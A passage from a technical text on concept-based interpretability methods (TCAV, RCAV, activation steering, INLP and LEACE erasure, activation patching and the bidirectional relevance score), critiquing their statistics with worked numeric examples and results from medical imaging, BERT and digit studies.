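Part of the trouble is that the t-test compares the average score with 0.5. Suppose the scores average 0.52 over 500 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045, so the average is more than four standard errors from 0.5. The result is highly significant, even if directions fitted to meaningless labels often score 0.52 or more. Pfau and colleagues instead shuffle the labels of the concept pictures, refit the direction and recompute the score, up to 500 times. The p-value is the share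 of shuffled scores at least as extreme as the real one. The table shows how often each test found an effect of texture on sharks, before any correction for testing several layers.

| Test | With TCAV's derivative | With a finite shift |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Comparison with random directions | 80% | 40% |
| Comparison with shuffled labels | 60% | 13% |

After correction, the finite shift with shuffled labels gave no false positives. These false-positive rates are approximate because the network may use texture to identify sharks. Still, a test that accepts every concept in every layer can't help an analyst choose between them.

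### Finite shifts along the direction

The finite shift in that table comes from Robust Concept Activation Vectors, or RCAV, the method Pfau and colleagues propose. With *h* as the predicted probability of a class and α as the length of the step, the score for one input is

*s*(*x*) = *h*(*a*(*x*) + α*v*) − *h*(*a*(*x*))

RCAV runs the full head on the shifted activation, so its score includes the effects of thresholds and curvature that a derivative misses. For a whole class, RCAV still counts signs, as TCAV does. It improves on TCAV mainly in explaining individual predictions.

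To test this, Pfau and colleagues raised the contrast of the cancerous tissue in a set of lymph node images and trained a network on them, so that contrast became a shortcut to the diagnosis. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how the prediction changed. For any two images, a good score should identify the one whose prediction is more sensitive to contrast. In one layer, RCAV did so for 92% of pairs and TCAV's derivative for 45%. In three other layers, RCAV scored 83–91% and TCAV 68–70%, so the first comparison somewhat overstates the difference.

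RCAV scored only 64% on pictures of clothes with altered textures, against 53% for TCAV. A single direction accounted for 24–44% of the change in activations caused by altering texture, depending on the layer, compared with 37–84% for contrast. If a concept moves different inputs in different directions, shifting activations along a single direction can't reproduce the concept's effect.

A long step can also produce an activation that no real input would. If sizes in the dataset run from 1 to 5, a step of 10 gives sizes from 11 to 15, and the head's response there has little to do with its response to real tissue. Pfau and colleagues used a step of 10 throughout. When they varied the length from 0.1 to 100 in one layer, the share of correctly ordered pairs stayed between 81% and 94%. They suggest choosing a length that moves the predicted probability by 0.001 to 0.1. This limits the change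 in the output but not the distance from real activations, which an analyst can check by comparing *v* · *a*(*x*) + α with the range of *v* · *a* over real inputs. Shifts of the same length in random directions show how much the output moves for reasons unrelated to the concept.

### Steering and the labels on the answers

Researchers who study language models also use finite shifts, which they call activation steering. They add a direction to the model's activations while it answers and check whether the answers change as intended. A random direction of the same length is a common control. But even if the chosen direction has a much larger effect than the random one, the effect may not come from the intended concept.

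Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested this with questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They built their directions from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. A direction from "taboo" towards "expected" should make the model favour C, but this might be because the direction represents the idea of expected behaviour or because it promotes the letter C. To distinguish these explanations, they kept each direction fixed and reassigned the letters. The table shows the change in preference for the target answer over the one it was meant to replace, measured in log-likelihood and averaged over four models, after subtracting the effect of random directions.

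| Meaning of A / B / C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original letters, the two explanations predict the same result. In all five other arrangements, the shift followed the letter more than the meaning, and in two of them the model moved away from the intended meaning. A small component of the direction, to which the choice of letter was especially sensitive, had 15.4% of the direction's squared length but produced 96.3% of its effect on the letters. Directions built from activations at the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared, had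 almost no effect on the letters.

This pattern has exceptions. When Gao and colleagues also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3, one of the four models, Qwen, followed the meaning more than the letter. On another dataset, about whether actions are bad, ok or good, the average effect followed the meaning in all five rearrangements. So relabelling the answers is a necessary control in each new case. Testing without answer options also helps, because a published direction for refusal strongly shifted two models' multiple-choice answers towards refusing but did not make them refuse more when they wrote their own replies.

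### Erasure

Instead of strengthening a concept, a researcher can remove it and see what the network does without it. The simplest way is to project the activation onto the space perpendicular to the concept's direction:

*a*′ = *a* − (*v* · *a*)*v*

With *v* = (1, 0), the patch (3, 1) in the two-number network becomes (0, 1), and its tumour score drops from 6 to 0.

*Null It Out* (2020) observes that a new linear classifier can often still recover a concept after one projection, because several directions carry part of it. It therefore introduces iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects out the directions that the classifier uses, and repeats this on what remains until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common class. Multiplying the projections gives one matrix that removes all the directions the classifiers used.

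Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to find out which grammatical properties the language model BERT needs to predict words. For each property, they trained a probe, erased the property from the activations that feed the word-prediction layer, and measured how many words the unchanged layer still predicted correctly. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before erasure, accuracy was 94%.

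| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
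| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could identify where phrases start and end with over 80% accuracy, but erasing that information didn't lower word accuracy. The earlier warning that probing performance did not correlate with a property's importance comes from the same study. That finding is based on only six properties, so the phrase results are more persuasive.

The drop from 94% to 7% is much weaker evidence for the influence of grammatical relations than it seems, because INLP removed 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and removing as many at random was nearly as harmful. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties and compared INLP with two more precise erasers, mean projection and LEACE. For each class, mean projection removes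 the direction from the average of all other classes to that class's average. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had found that a single projection of this kind hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbs the other relations between words less. LEACE provably prevents any linear classifier from recovering the concept. The table gives word accuracy after erasure, with accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in brackets.

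| Eraser | Grammatical relation | Detailed part of speech | Basic part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, random removal reduced accuracy more than erasing the property did in two of the three cases, so the drop in those cases can't be attributed to the property. With the other two erasers, every property passed the control, but the effects were far smaller. Erasing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points, compared with 85 with INLP.

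### How LEACE works and what it leaves behind

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average activation. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the concept and each number in the activation. Many transformations achieve this, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance:

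*r*(*a*) = *a* − *W*⁺*PW*(*a* − *ā*)

Here *ā* is the average activation. The matrix *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, *P* picks out the part that covaries with the concept, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts that part from the activation. The formula also works for a measured concept such as nuclei area, but the guarantee then covers only least-squares regression.

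The choice of erasure method can change where a concept seems to matter as well as how much. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment one layer at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and the LEACE method had its largest at layer 11. INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE only 17.

Even a perfect linear eraser also removes whatever correlates with the concept. In the hospital example, where advanced tumours had darker dye, the three patches have (size, stain) activations of (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3). Size and stain rise together, so erasing stain with LEACE moves all three patches to the average, (3, 2), and their scores of 4, 6 and 8 all become 6. This makes stain seem to have a large influence, although the head multiplies it by zero.

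To control for damage to other information, Elazar and colleagues give the network the correct labels for the erased property, retrain the final part and check whether performance recovers. It did for most of their properties, but only to 74% for grammatical relations. In the hospital example, though, this control would miss the error, because a retrained head could use the stain labels to work out size. A better remedy is to fit the eraser on patches in which size and stain vary independently. LEACE would then remove only the stain number, and the scores would stay the same. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes an alternative eraser, SPLINCE, which preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label.

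Nonlinear information survives linear erasure. In the earlier example of two numbers that are each +1 or −1, with their product as the concept, both values of the concept have the same average activation, so LEACE changes nothing and the head can still use the concept. A null result after linear erasure therefore rules out only the use of linearly readable information. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can hide a concept from every possible nonlinear reader without other damage, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

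Erasing a concept, like shifting an activation too far, can produce unrealistic activations. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that deleting a concept has no clear definition. Setting it to zero is common, but giving the nuclei in a patch a size of zero does not remove the concept of size. A nonlinear head may respond unpredictably to the resulting activation. They also cite work showing that someone can hide a network's reliance on a feature by altering its behaviour on unrealistic inputs. Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025) say in an earlier paper, *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, that the problem is milder at the last hidden layer, where the head is linear.

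### Keeping or retraining the head

After erasing a concept, a researcher can run the original head on the erased activations to test whether that head used the concept, or train a new head on them to test whether the remaining information can replace it. If the new head does just as well, the concept was not necessary for the task, but the original head may still have relied on it heavily.

*LEACE* reports an experiment that includes both measurements. A classifier predicts people's professions from BERT's activations for their short biographies, and it recognises some professions more reliably for one gender than for the other. The gap below summarises that difference across professions.

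| Classifier | Accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Gender erased, same classifier | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Gender erased, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

With the classifier unchanged, erasing gender cut the gap by more than half, which suggests that much of the gap depended on linearly readable gender information. Refitting the classifier reversed about two thirds of that reduction. The refitted result therefore understates how much the original classifier relied on gender, and the middle row overstates how much the gap would shrink if a developer erased gender and then retrained.

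The gap may have returned because LEACE equalises averages over the whole dataset, whereas the gap concerns people within one profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* draws this distinction. Suppose one number in the activation averages +1 for female nurses and −1 for male nurses, and the reverse for surgeons. If the four groups are equally large, the number averages 0 for both women and men, so LEACE leaves it unchanged and it still separates women from men among nurses.

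### Activation patching

In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of the activation from the second into the first, and lets the head finish the calculation. Copying the whole activation at the split would only reproduce the second input's output. The researcher therefore copies a part, such as the vector at one position in the image, as Huang and Chang did in their counting network. To copy only what lies along a direction *v* of length 1, the researcher computes

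patched activation = *a*(*x*) + [*v* · (*a*(*x*′) − *a*(*x*))]*v*

where *x* is the first input and *x*′ the second. The influence is the head's output on the patched activation minus its output on *a*(*x*).

The copied values come from a real input, so there is no need to decide what a deleted concept should look like. However, copying a vector copies everything it encodes. If the second patch of tissue has larger nuclei, darker dye and more crowded cells, any of the three might have changed the output. The best control is a pair of inputs that differ only in the concept. Another useful control is to copy values between inputs that have the same nuclei size but differ in other ways. If the output changes just as much, nuclei size was not responsible for the original change.

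Patching along a single direction carries less unwanted information, but it can produce a false positive. Suppose a layer has two numbers, (*p*, *q*), where *p* is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent. The head does not use *p*. It outputs *q*, which is 0 for every real input, so the concept has no influence on the output.

If we now patch from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), the activations differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). The patched activation is therefore (0, 1), and the output rises from 0 to 1. Because of the real difference in *p*, the patch switches on *q*, which no real input does. The diagonal still works as a probe, since its inner product with the activation separates inputs with the concept from those without it.

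Researchers can catch this error with two checks. Patching *p* and *q* separately has no effect, because the head ignores *p*, and *q* is 0 in both inputs. Copying the whole activation has no effect either. If patching one direction changes the output but copying the whole activation doesn't, this strongly suggests that the patch has activated a route the network doesn't normally use.

### Changing the concept in the input

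All the methods so far intervene inside the network. A researcher can also change the concept in the input, for example by darkening the dye in a picture, and run the whole network again. The average result is the causal concept effect:

causal concept effect = average of [*f*(*x* with the concept) − *f*(*x* without the concept)], where *f*(*x*) = *h*(*a*(*x*))

Only the concept may change in the input. The calculation doesn't use a concept direction, so a badly fitted probe can't distort it. This is why Pfau and colleagues used small changes in image contrast as their standard for judging TCAV and RCAV.

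The causal concept effect includes every route from the input to the output, so it can differ from an effect measured inside the network without either being wrong. This happens in the earlier case of a dye that makes the early layers overestimate nuclei size. A hospital needs the causal concept effect to know whether a new dye will change its diagnoses, but finding the part of the network responsible also requires an internal measurement.

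Elazar and colleagues intervened on activations partly because changing the input is difficult. A program can easily adjust contrast without moving any cells, but changing nuclei area requires redrawing the nuclei and deciding whether the surrounding tissue should shrink, move or disappear beneath them. Each choice alters something else that the network might use.

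## How does the bidirectional relevance score combine the two?

The bidirectional relevance score, or Br, multiplies the R² of a concept's direction by a summary of the output's sensitivity along that direction. Graziani and colleagues introduced it in 2018 together with regression concept vectors. They wanted a score for a whole set of inputs that, unlike TCAV, doesn't ignore the size of the sensitivities. The formula is

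Br = R² × (μ / σ)

where μ is the mean sensitivity over the test inputs and σ is the standard deviation of those sensitivities. "Bidirectional" refers to the sign. In a tumour classifier with a positive R², a positive Br means that moving the activations towards higher values of the concept raises the predicted probability of tumour on average. A negative Br means that it lowers the probability.

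### From sensitivities to a score

Graziani and colleagues start from the coefficient of variation, σ/μ, a common measure of how spread out values are relative to their mean. Dividing R² by it gives the formula, R² × μ/σ. Suppose three patches have sensitivities of 1, 2 and 3. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so μ/σ is 2. Sensitivities of −2, 2 and 6 have the same mean but a standard deviation of 4, so μ/σ is 0.5. The ratio is higher when the sensitivities are more consistent, but multiplying them all by ten would leave it unchanged.

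The last step is to divide every concept's score by the largest absolute score, so that all scores fall between −1 and 1. The table shows the calculation for four invented concepts, whose largest absolute score is 1.6.

| Concept | Sensitivities | μ/σ | R² | R² × μ/σ | Scaled Br | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 1 |
| B | −2, 2, 6 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
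| C | −1, −2, −3 | −2 | 0.80 | −1.60 | −1 | 0 |
| D | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1 |

A and D have identical sensitivities and the same TCAV score. Only R² separates them.

Graziani and colleagues (2020) say that the scaling allows a fair comparison between concepts with different directions, and that a score near 1 or −1 counts as large if the set of concepts is reasonably big. A scaled score still depends on which concepts are in the set, so A would score 1 if C were left out.

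The description of R² also changed slightly, from how closely the vector fits the concept measures in the 2018 paper to how well it predicts them on unseen data in the 2020 paper. *Deep Learning Interpretability*, a later book chapter from the same group, explains that a correlation that holds on new images is less likely to be spurious.

### Continuity and selectivity

Graziani and colleagues based Br on two principles from *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017). The first is continuity, which means that if two inputs are nearly equivalent, the explanations of their predictions should be too. To measure it, one looks for the pair of inputs with the largest change in explanation relative to the distance between them.

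Explanations that use gradients often do badly on continuity. For example, the output max(*x*₁, *x*₂) changes continuously as *x*₂ overtakes *x*₁, but its gradient jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Br also uses gradients, but dividing by σ partly offsets this problem, because a concept whose sensitivity jumps from patch to patch gets a lower score. This corresponds only loosely to continuity, which concerns inputs that are close together, while σ measures spread over all the test inputs, including patches that look nothing alike.

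The second principle, selectivity, is that relevance should go to the variables with the strongest impact on the output. The usual test for images removes the region with the highest relevance, records the output, and repeats this until nothing is left. The faster the output drops, the better the explanation. The mean sensitivity is the part of Br that reflects a concept's effect on the output. Graziani and colleagues evaluated Br by its statistical significance and did not run such a removal test for concepts.

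### The breast cancer experiment

The breast cancer network in the 2018 experiment was a ResNet101, a 101-layer image classifier pretrained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned on Camelyon16 and Camelyon17, two public collections of lymph node slides. Its accuracy was about six points below the 98.7% of a leading patch classifier, but Graziani and colleagues considered the network good enough for a meaningful analysis.

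The 300 patches that supplied the concept directions came from a separate dataset without tumour labels. For each patch, the researchers computed six measures:

- the average area of the nuclei
- their eccentricity, or how elongated they are
- their Euler number, which counts connected pieces minus holes
- the contrast of their texture, or how much neighbouring pixels differ in brightness
- the correlation of their texture, or how well one pixel's brightness predicts its neighbour's
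- their angular second moment (ASM), which is high for uniform textures

They then computed sensitivities on 300 Camelyon17 patches and repeated the analysis 30 times. They used a two-tailed t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5 and the average Br from 0, with a significance level of 0.01 and a correction for testing several concepts.

| Concept | p-value with TCAV | p-value with Br |
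|---|---|---|
| Texture correlation | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| ASM | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Area | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Contrast | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Eccentricity | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Euler number | 0.01 | 1.0 |

The last two rows are the best experimental support for Br. The regression could not predict these two concepts, so their directions may be little better than random. TCAV still gives the Euler number a p-value of 0.01, which Graziani and colleagues count as significant, while Br gives it 1.0. Neither score is significant for eccentricity, but TCAV is much closer to significance.

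It is less clear how much of this is due to R². If R² were low but constant across all 30 repetitions, it would shrink every Br score by the same factor without changing the t-test's p-value, because the test divides the mean by the variation between repetitions. But the R² for the Euler number was unstable as well as low, which probably made Br unstable too. Br also differs from TCAV by using μ/σ instead of a count of signs. Testing μ/σ without R² would show which of the two changes was responsible.

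Nor does a Br near zero rule out that the network uses the Euler number in a form that the regression missed.

### TCAV and Br for the concepts that remained

In 2018, contrast had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25, while texture correlation had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1. The 2020 paper repeats the comparison for the four concepts with an adequate R². The table also gives each concept's correlation with the network's output on the concept patches, as reported in Graziani's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Interpretability of Deep Learning for Medical Image Classification*.

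| Concept | Correlation with output | TCAV | Br |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Area | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| ASM | −0.20 | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Texture correlation | −0.30 | 0.01 | −1 |

Br has the same sign as the correlation in all four rows, which Graziani counts in Br's favour. The rankings differ, though, with contrast having the strongest correlation with the output but only the third-largest Br. They need not agree, because the correlation describes an association across patches, while Br describes a response to small steps inside the network.

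Area has a TCAV score of 0.34, so a step towards larger nuclei raises the tumour output for only about a third of the patches, yet its Br is positive. If both scores come from the same sensitivities, the positive sensitivities must be large enough to outweigh the more numerous negative ones. Pathologists associate larger nuclei with higher tumour grades, so Br has the sign they would expect, although it is the weakest of the four scores.

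R² has little effect on this ranking. Graziani computed the thesis's scores at the late layer res5a, where R² for the four concepts ranges from 0.43 to 0.50 without pooling and from 0.52 to 0.62 with average pooling. If the 2020 scores come from the same layer, the tenfold difference between area and texture correlation is almost entirely due to the sensitivities. R² would have mattered most for eccentricity and the Euler number, which the researchers had already excluded.

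### Handwritten digits

The 2020 paper also tests Br on an easier problem, in which a small network with one hidden layer distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. A first check used the numbers of black and white pixels as concepts. These numbers always add up to the same total, so their directions should be exactly opposite, and the angle between them was 180 degrees.

The main comparison used three measures of a digit's shape. A positive Br means a shift towards "one".

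| Concept | R² | Br | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.95 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Eccentricity | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| Perimeter | 0.91 | −0.92 | 0 |

The signs are right, since ones are elongated and zeros have a longer outline and cover more pixels. A TCAV score of 0 means that no input had a positive sensitivity, and it is as far from the neutral 0.5 as a score of 1 is. Graziani and colleagues therefore seem a little unfair when they say that TCAV identifies only eccentricity as relevant. But Br does make the negative effect much easier to see.

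The results for eccentricity and perimeter are also largely redundant. Their directions are 174 degrees apart, so a step towards a more elongated digit is almost the same as a step towards a shorter outline. All three concepts differ strongly between the two digits, so the experiment doesn't test how Br treats a concept that the network encodes well but ignores.

### From one output to a matrix

The original score assumes a single output, such as the probability of tumour. For a network with *K* classes, the 2020 paper computes a separate score for every combination of an output *m* and an input class *k*:

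Br(*m*, *k*) = R² × μ(*m*, *k*) / σ(*m*, *k*)

Here μ(*m*, *k*) is the average sensitivity of output *m* over inputs in class *k*, and σ(*m*, *k*) is the standard deviation. The sensitivities use the raw outputs, before the network converts them into probabilities. The scores form a *K* × *K* matrix, with a row for each output and a column for each input class. If there are several concepts, the analyst stacks their matrices and scales the scores across concepts.

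The diagonal shows how a concept affects the output for the correct class. The other cells show how it affects the wrong outputs, which can help a developer investigate errors. For a network that recognises all ten digits, Graziani and colleagues conclude from the matrix for eccentricity that a vertically stretched three is more likely to be misclassified as a nine, a seven or a five. A positive score in one of those cells doesn't fully explain an error, because the prediction changes only if the wrong output exceeds the output for "three". The test set for these scores had 30 images. If they were spread over all ten digits, each standard deviation would come from only about three images.

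R² is the same in every cell of a concept's matrix, because the probe doesn't involve the outputs. All the variation within a matrix therefore comes from the sensitivities, and R² affects only comparisons between concepts.

*Deep Learning Interpretability* applies Br to a network that grades retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the blood vessels in premature babies' eyes, as normal, "pre-plus" or "plus", the most severe class. For plus images, the median curvature of the vessels had the highest score, 1.0, while mean vessel diameter and median tortuosity both had 0.56. For normal images, mean diameter had a score of −0.99, so wider vessels lowered the output for "normal". The chapter reports that the high relevance of curvature and tortuosity matches what ophthalmologists expect. However, ophthalmologists had helped to choose the six concepts from a much longer list, which weakens this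 support.

In this application, the scaling gives the top concept in each layer a score of 1 or −1, so the scores can't be used to compare a concept's importance across layers. Yeche, Harrison and Berthier (2019), in *UBS*, proposed a different score that allows this comparison. They used it with regression concept vectors for radiomic features, which are measurements computed from medical scans. They also argued that TCAV's metrics adapt poorly to activations with many dimensions.

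### A change in the reason for including R²

In the 2018 study, Graziani and colleagues correlated each concept with the network's output before fitting any directions. They expected that an irrelevant concept would have a low correlation and that the activations should not encode it, so a good regression would be unlikely. On this view, a high R² is itself a sign of relevance, so multiplying it by another sign of relevance makes sense. The stain number in the earlier two-number network is a counterexample, since a probe recovers it perfectly but the head does not use it.

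The 2020 paper keeps the same formula but no longer relies on this expectation. R² now measures only the concept's presence in the activations, as a check on whether the direction represents the concept. The mean sensitivity measures the concept's influence.

Graziani's thesis also kept the formula, but warned that the relevance scores describe correlations, not cause and effect. In its example, a watermark appears mostly on images of one class, and the explanation could present it as relevant even if a good classifier ignores it. A year earlier, Graziani and colleagues had suggested that physicians could use concept-based explanations to check whether the network maintains cause–effect links.

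The warning is perhaps too broad when applied to the sensitivity itself, which is a real property of the head. The correlation affects the direction along which the sensitivity is measured. If watermarks and tumours occur together in the concept images, a regression for "watermark" may put weight on signs of tumour, which the head does respond to.

### The case for multiplying

R² is worth including even without the 2018 assumption. Sensitivity is measured along a direction, and only the regression connects that direction to the named concept. Any direction has a derivative, even a random one, and if the derivative has the same sign for most inputs, the TCAV score will be close to 0 or 1. In the invented example, TCAV gives concept D a perfect score although D's direction predicts almost none of the concept's variance. A pathologist who saw that score next to "Euler number" would draw a conclusion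 about the shape of nuclei from a direction almost unrelated to it. Multiplying by R² gives such a direction almost no relevance, so the pathologist doesn't have to check R² separately to avoid the mistake.

Graziani and colleagues give this reason in words, but some arithmetic also supports using a product. In an ordinary least-squares fit, patches whose measured area is 10 units larger have a predicted area that is larger by 10 × R² on average, or 6 units if R² is 0.6. If each unit of predicted area raises the tumour output by 0.02 and nothing else in the activation changes, the output rises by 0.12, which is 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 per unit of measured area. With an R² of 0, the estimate is 0. Br is a different quantity, because it divides the mean sensitivity by σ instead of expressing it per unit of area, but the calculation shows why R² is a natural multiplier.

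Because the score is a product, it falls gradually as R² falls. An analyst could instead drop every concept whose R² is below some cutoff, much as Graziani and colleagues did with eccentricity and the Euler number. The analyst would then have to choose the cutoff, and a concept just above it would count in full.

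## What does a product of encoding and sensitivity hide?

In a product, a high value of one factor can make up for a low value of the other, so concepts with very different problems can get the same Br score. The division by σ, the probe and the final scaling cause other faults in Br. The worked examples and derivations below are original, and their numbers are invented unless a source is named.

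### Equal scores for different problems

Suppose an analyst tests two concepts in a tumour classifier.

| Concept | R² | μ/σ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclei area | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Crowding of cells | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The probe predicts area very well, but the output responds to it erratically. The standard deviation of the sensitivities is twice their mean, so if they follow a bell curve, larger nuclei lower the tumour output for about 31% of patches. The analyst should find out what distinguishes those patches from the rest. The output responds more consistently to crowding, but the probe misses half of the variance. The direction may therefore represent something else, so the sensible next step is to improve the probe or collect more patches. The score of 0.45 doesn't indicate which of these steps to take.

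In the digit experiment, Graziani and colleagues print R² next to Br, so a reader can divide Br by R² to recover the ratio, up to the scaling constant. This answers the objection for that experiment. But it is an argument for printing both factors, and a reader who has them gains little from the product.

### Small, consistent effects

Suppose two concepts have the same R². Along the first concept's direction, the sensitivities have a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.0005, so μ/σ is 2. Along the second's, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.2, so μ/σ is 1. The first concept has twice the Br of the second, although its average effect on the tumour probability is 200 times smaller.

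The second concept might be nuclei size in a network that relies on size only in crowded tissue. If half of the patches have a sensitivity of 0.4 and the other half have 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.2. A pathologist would want to know about this pattern, but dividing by σ lowers the concept's score because of it.

The sensitivities are already in the same units, because every concept direction has length 1 and the output is a probability, so the division isn't needed to remove units. Concepts do differ in how far real activations vary along their directions. If activations vary by 50 units along the first direction and 0.1 along the second, typical changes move the output by about 0.05 and 0.02, and the first concept's higher rank is justified. But showing this requires the spread of the activations, and σ is the spread of the sensitivities.

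A better defence is that μ/σ resembles a t-statistic, which divides a mean by its standard error. A high ratio does make it unlikely that the average sensitivity is positive only because of the choice of test patches. The greater doubt usually concerns the concept direction, though, and σ contains no information about that. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, warn that variation across inputs does not measure the uncertainty in an estimated concept vector. They calculate that uncertainty separately for each input:

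τ² = *z*ᵀΣ*z*

Here *z* is the gradient of the output for that input, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the concept vector, which describes how the vector would vary if the analyst fitted it to new examples. Dividing a sensitivity by its own τ shows whether its sign is trustworthy. A concept vector fitted to 30 pictures could give almost identical sensitivities on every patch, and so a high μ/σ, but those sensitivities could change sign if the vector were fitted to another 30 pictures.

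### The last layer

The size of an effect disappears from Br completely if the analyst studies the last layer before a sigmoid output. Many two-class networks, including the breast cancer classifier, end by taking a weighted sum of the last activation and turning it into a probability:

*f* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*w* · *a* + *b*)))

The slope of this curve is *f*(1 − *f*), so the gradient with respect to the activation is *f*(1 − *f*)*w*. The sensitivity along a concept direction *v* is therefore

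*S*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)(1 − *f*(*x*)) × (*w* · *v*)

The term *f*(1 − *f*) depends on the patch but not on the concept, while *w* · *v* depends on the concept but not on the patch. Writing *g* for *f*(1 − *f*), the mean and standard deviation over the test patches are

μ = (*w* · *v*) × (mean of *g*)

σ = |*w* · *v*| × (standard deviation of *g*)

When we divide μ by σ, the size of *w* · *v* cancels and only its sign remains:

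μ/σ = ± (mean of *g*) / (standard deviation of *g*)

All concepts tested on the same patches therefore have the same ratio, apart from the sign. Br then ranks them by R² alone.

The earlier two-number network, with weights of 2 for size and 0 for stain, shows how this can mislead. Suppose we add a sigmoid and the network gives three patches tumour probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, for which *g* is 0.25, 0.16 and 0.09. Suppose also that a little noise in the data tilts the fitted stain direction very slightly towards size.

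| | Size | Stain |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted direction | (1, 0) | (0.01, 1.00) |
| *w* · *v* | 2 | 0.02 |
| Sensitivities | 0.50, 0.32, 0.18 | 0.0050, 0.0032, 0.0018 |
| μ | 0.333 | 0.00333 |
| σ | 0.160 | 0.00160 |
| μ/σ | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| R² | 1.00 | very nearly 1.00 |
| Scaled Br | 1 | very nearly 1 |

The head does not use stain, yet stain scores as high as size. The mean sensitivities differ by a factor of 100, which would have alerted the analyst. If the regression had found the exact stain direction, (0, 1), every sensitivity to stain would be zero and the ratio would be 0/0.

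The published digit experiment seems close to this case, because its network, which separates zeros from ones, has only one hidden layer. If the derivation applied exactly, the scaled Br for eccentricity and perimeter would have an absolute value of 0.91/0.95, or about 0.96, but both published scores have an absolute value of 0.92. Dividing all three Br scores by their R² gives ratios within about 4% of each other, so the sensitivities contributed little except the signs. The small discrepancy might arise if the researchers recorded activations before the hidden layer's nonlinear step, or if R² and Br came from different repetitions.

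The multi-class version of Br uses raw outputs, and at the last layer a raw output is *w* · *a* + *b*. The sensitivity is then *w* · *v* for every input, which is also why a linear head gives a TCAV score of 0 or 1. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this commonly happens at the final average-pooling layer of popular image networks. Because the sensitivity doesn't vary, σ is zero, which makes Br infinite (as the 2020 paper acknowledges), or undefined if *w* · *v* is also zero. In practice, rounding errors might leave a tiny σ instead, making Br huge and meaningless.

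An analyst can avoid the exact form of the problem by choosing an earlier layer, which probably explains why the breast cancer scores differ so much between concepts with similar R². But it isn't clear how much earlier the layer must be. Aslam and colleagues compared TCAV scores at the final pooling layer with those at earlier layers, measuring agreement as 1 minus the average absolute difference. Five layers back, agreement was 0.885 for a network trained on skin lesions and 0.244 for the same architecture trained on everyday photographs. A second way of fitting CAVs gave 0.708 and 0.443. High agreement is a reason not to assume that moving back one or two layers solves the problem, though it doesn't prove that μ/σ is the same for every concept.

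Even at earlier layers, using a probability as the output multiplies every sensitivity by *f*(1 − *f*), so σ partly reflects how much the network's confidence varies across the test patches. Adding easy patches to the test set can change Br even if the network and the concept directions stay the same.

### Changing the probe without changing the network

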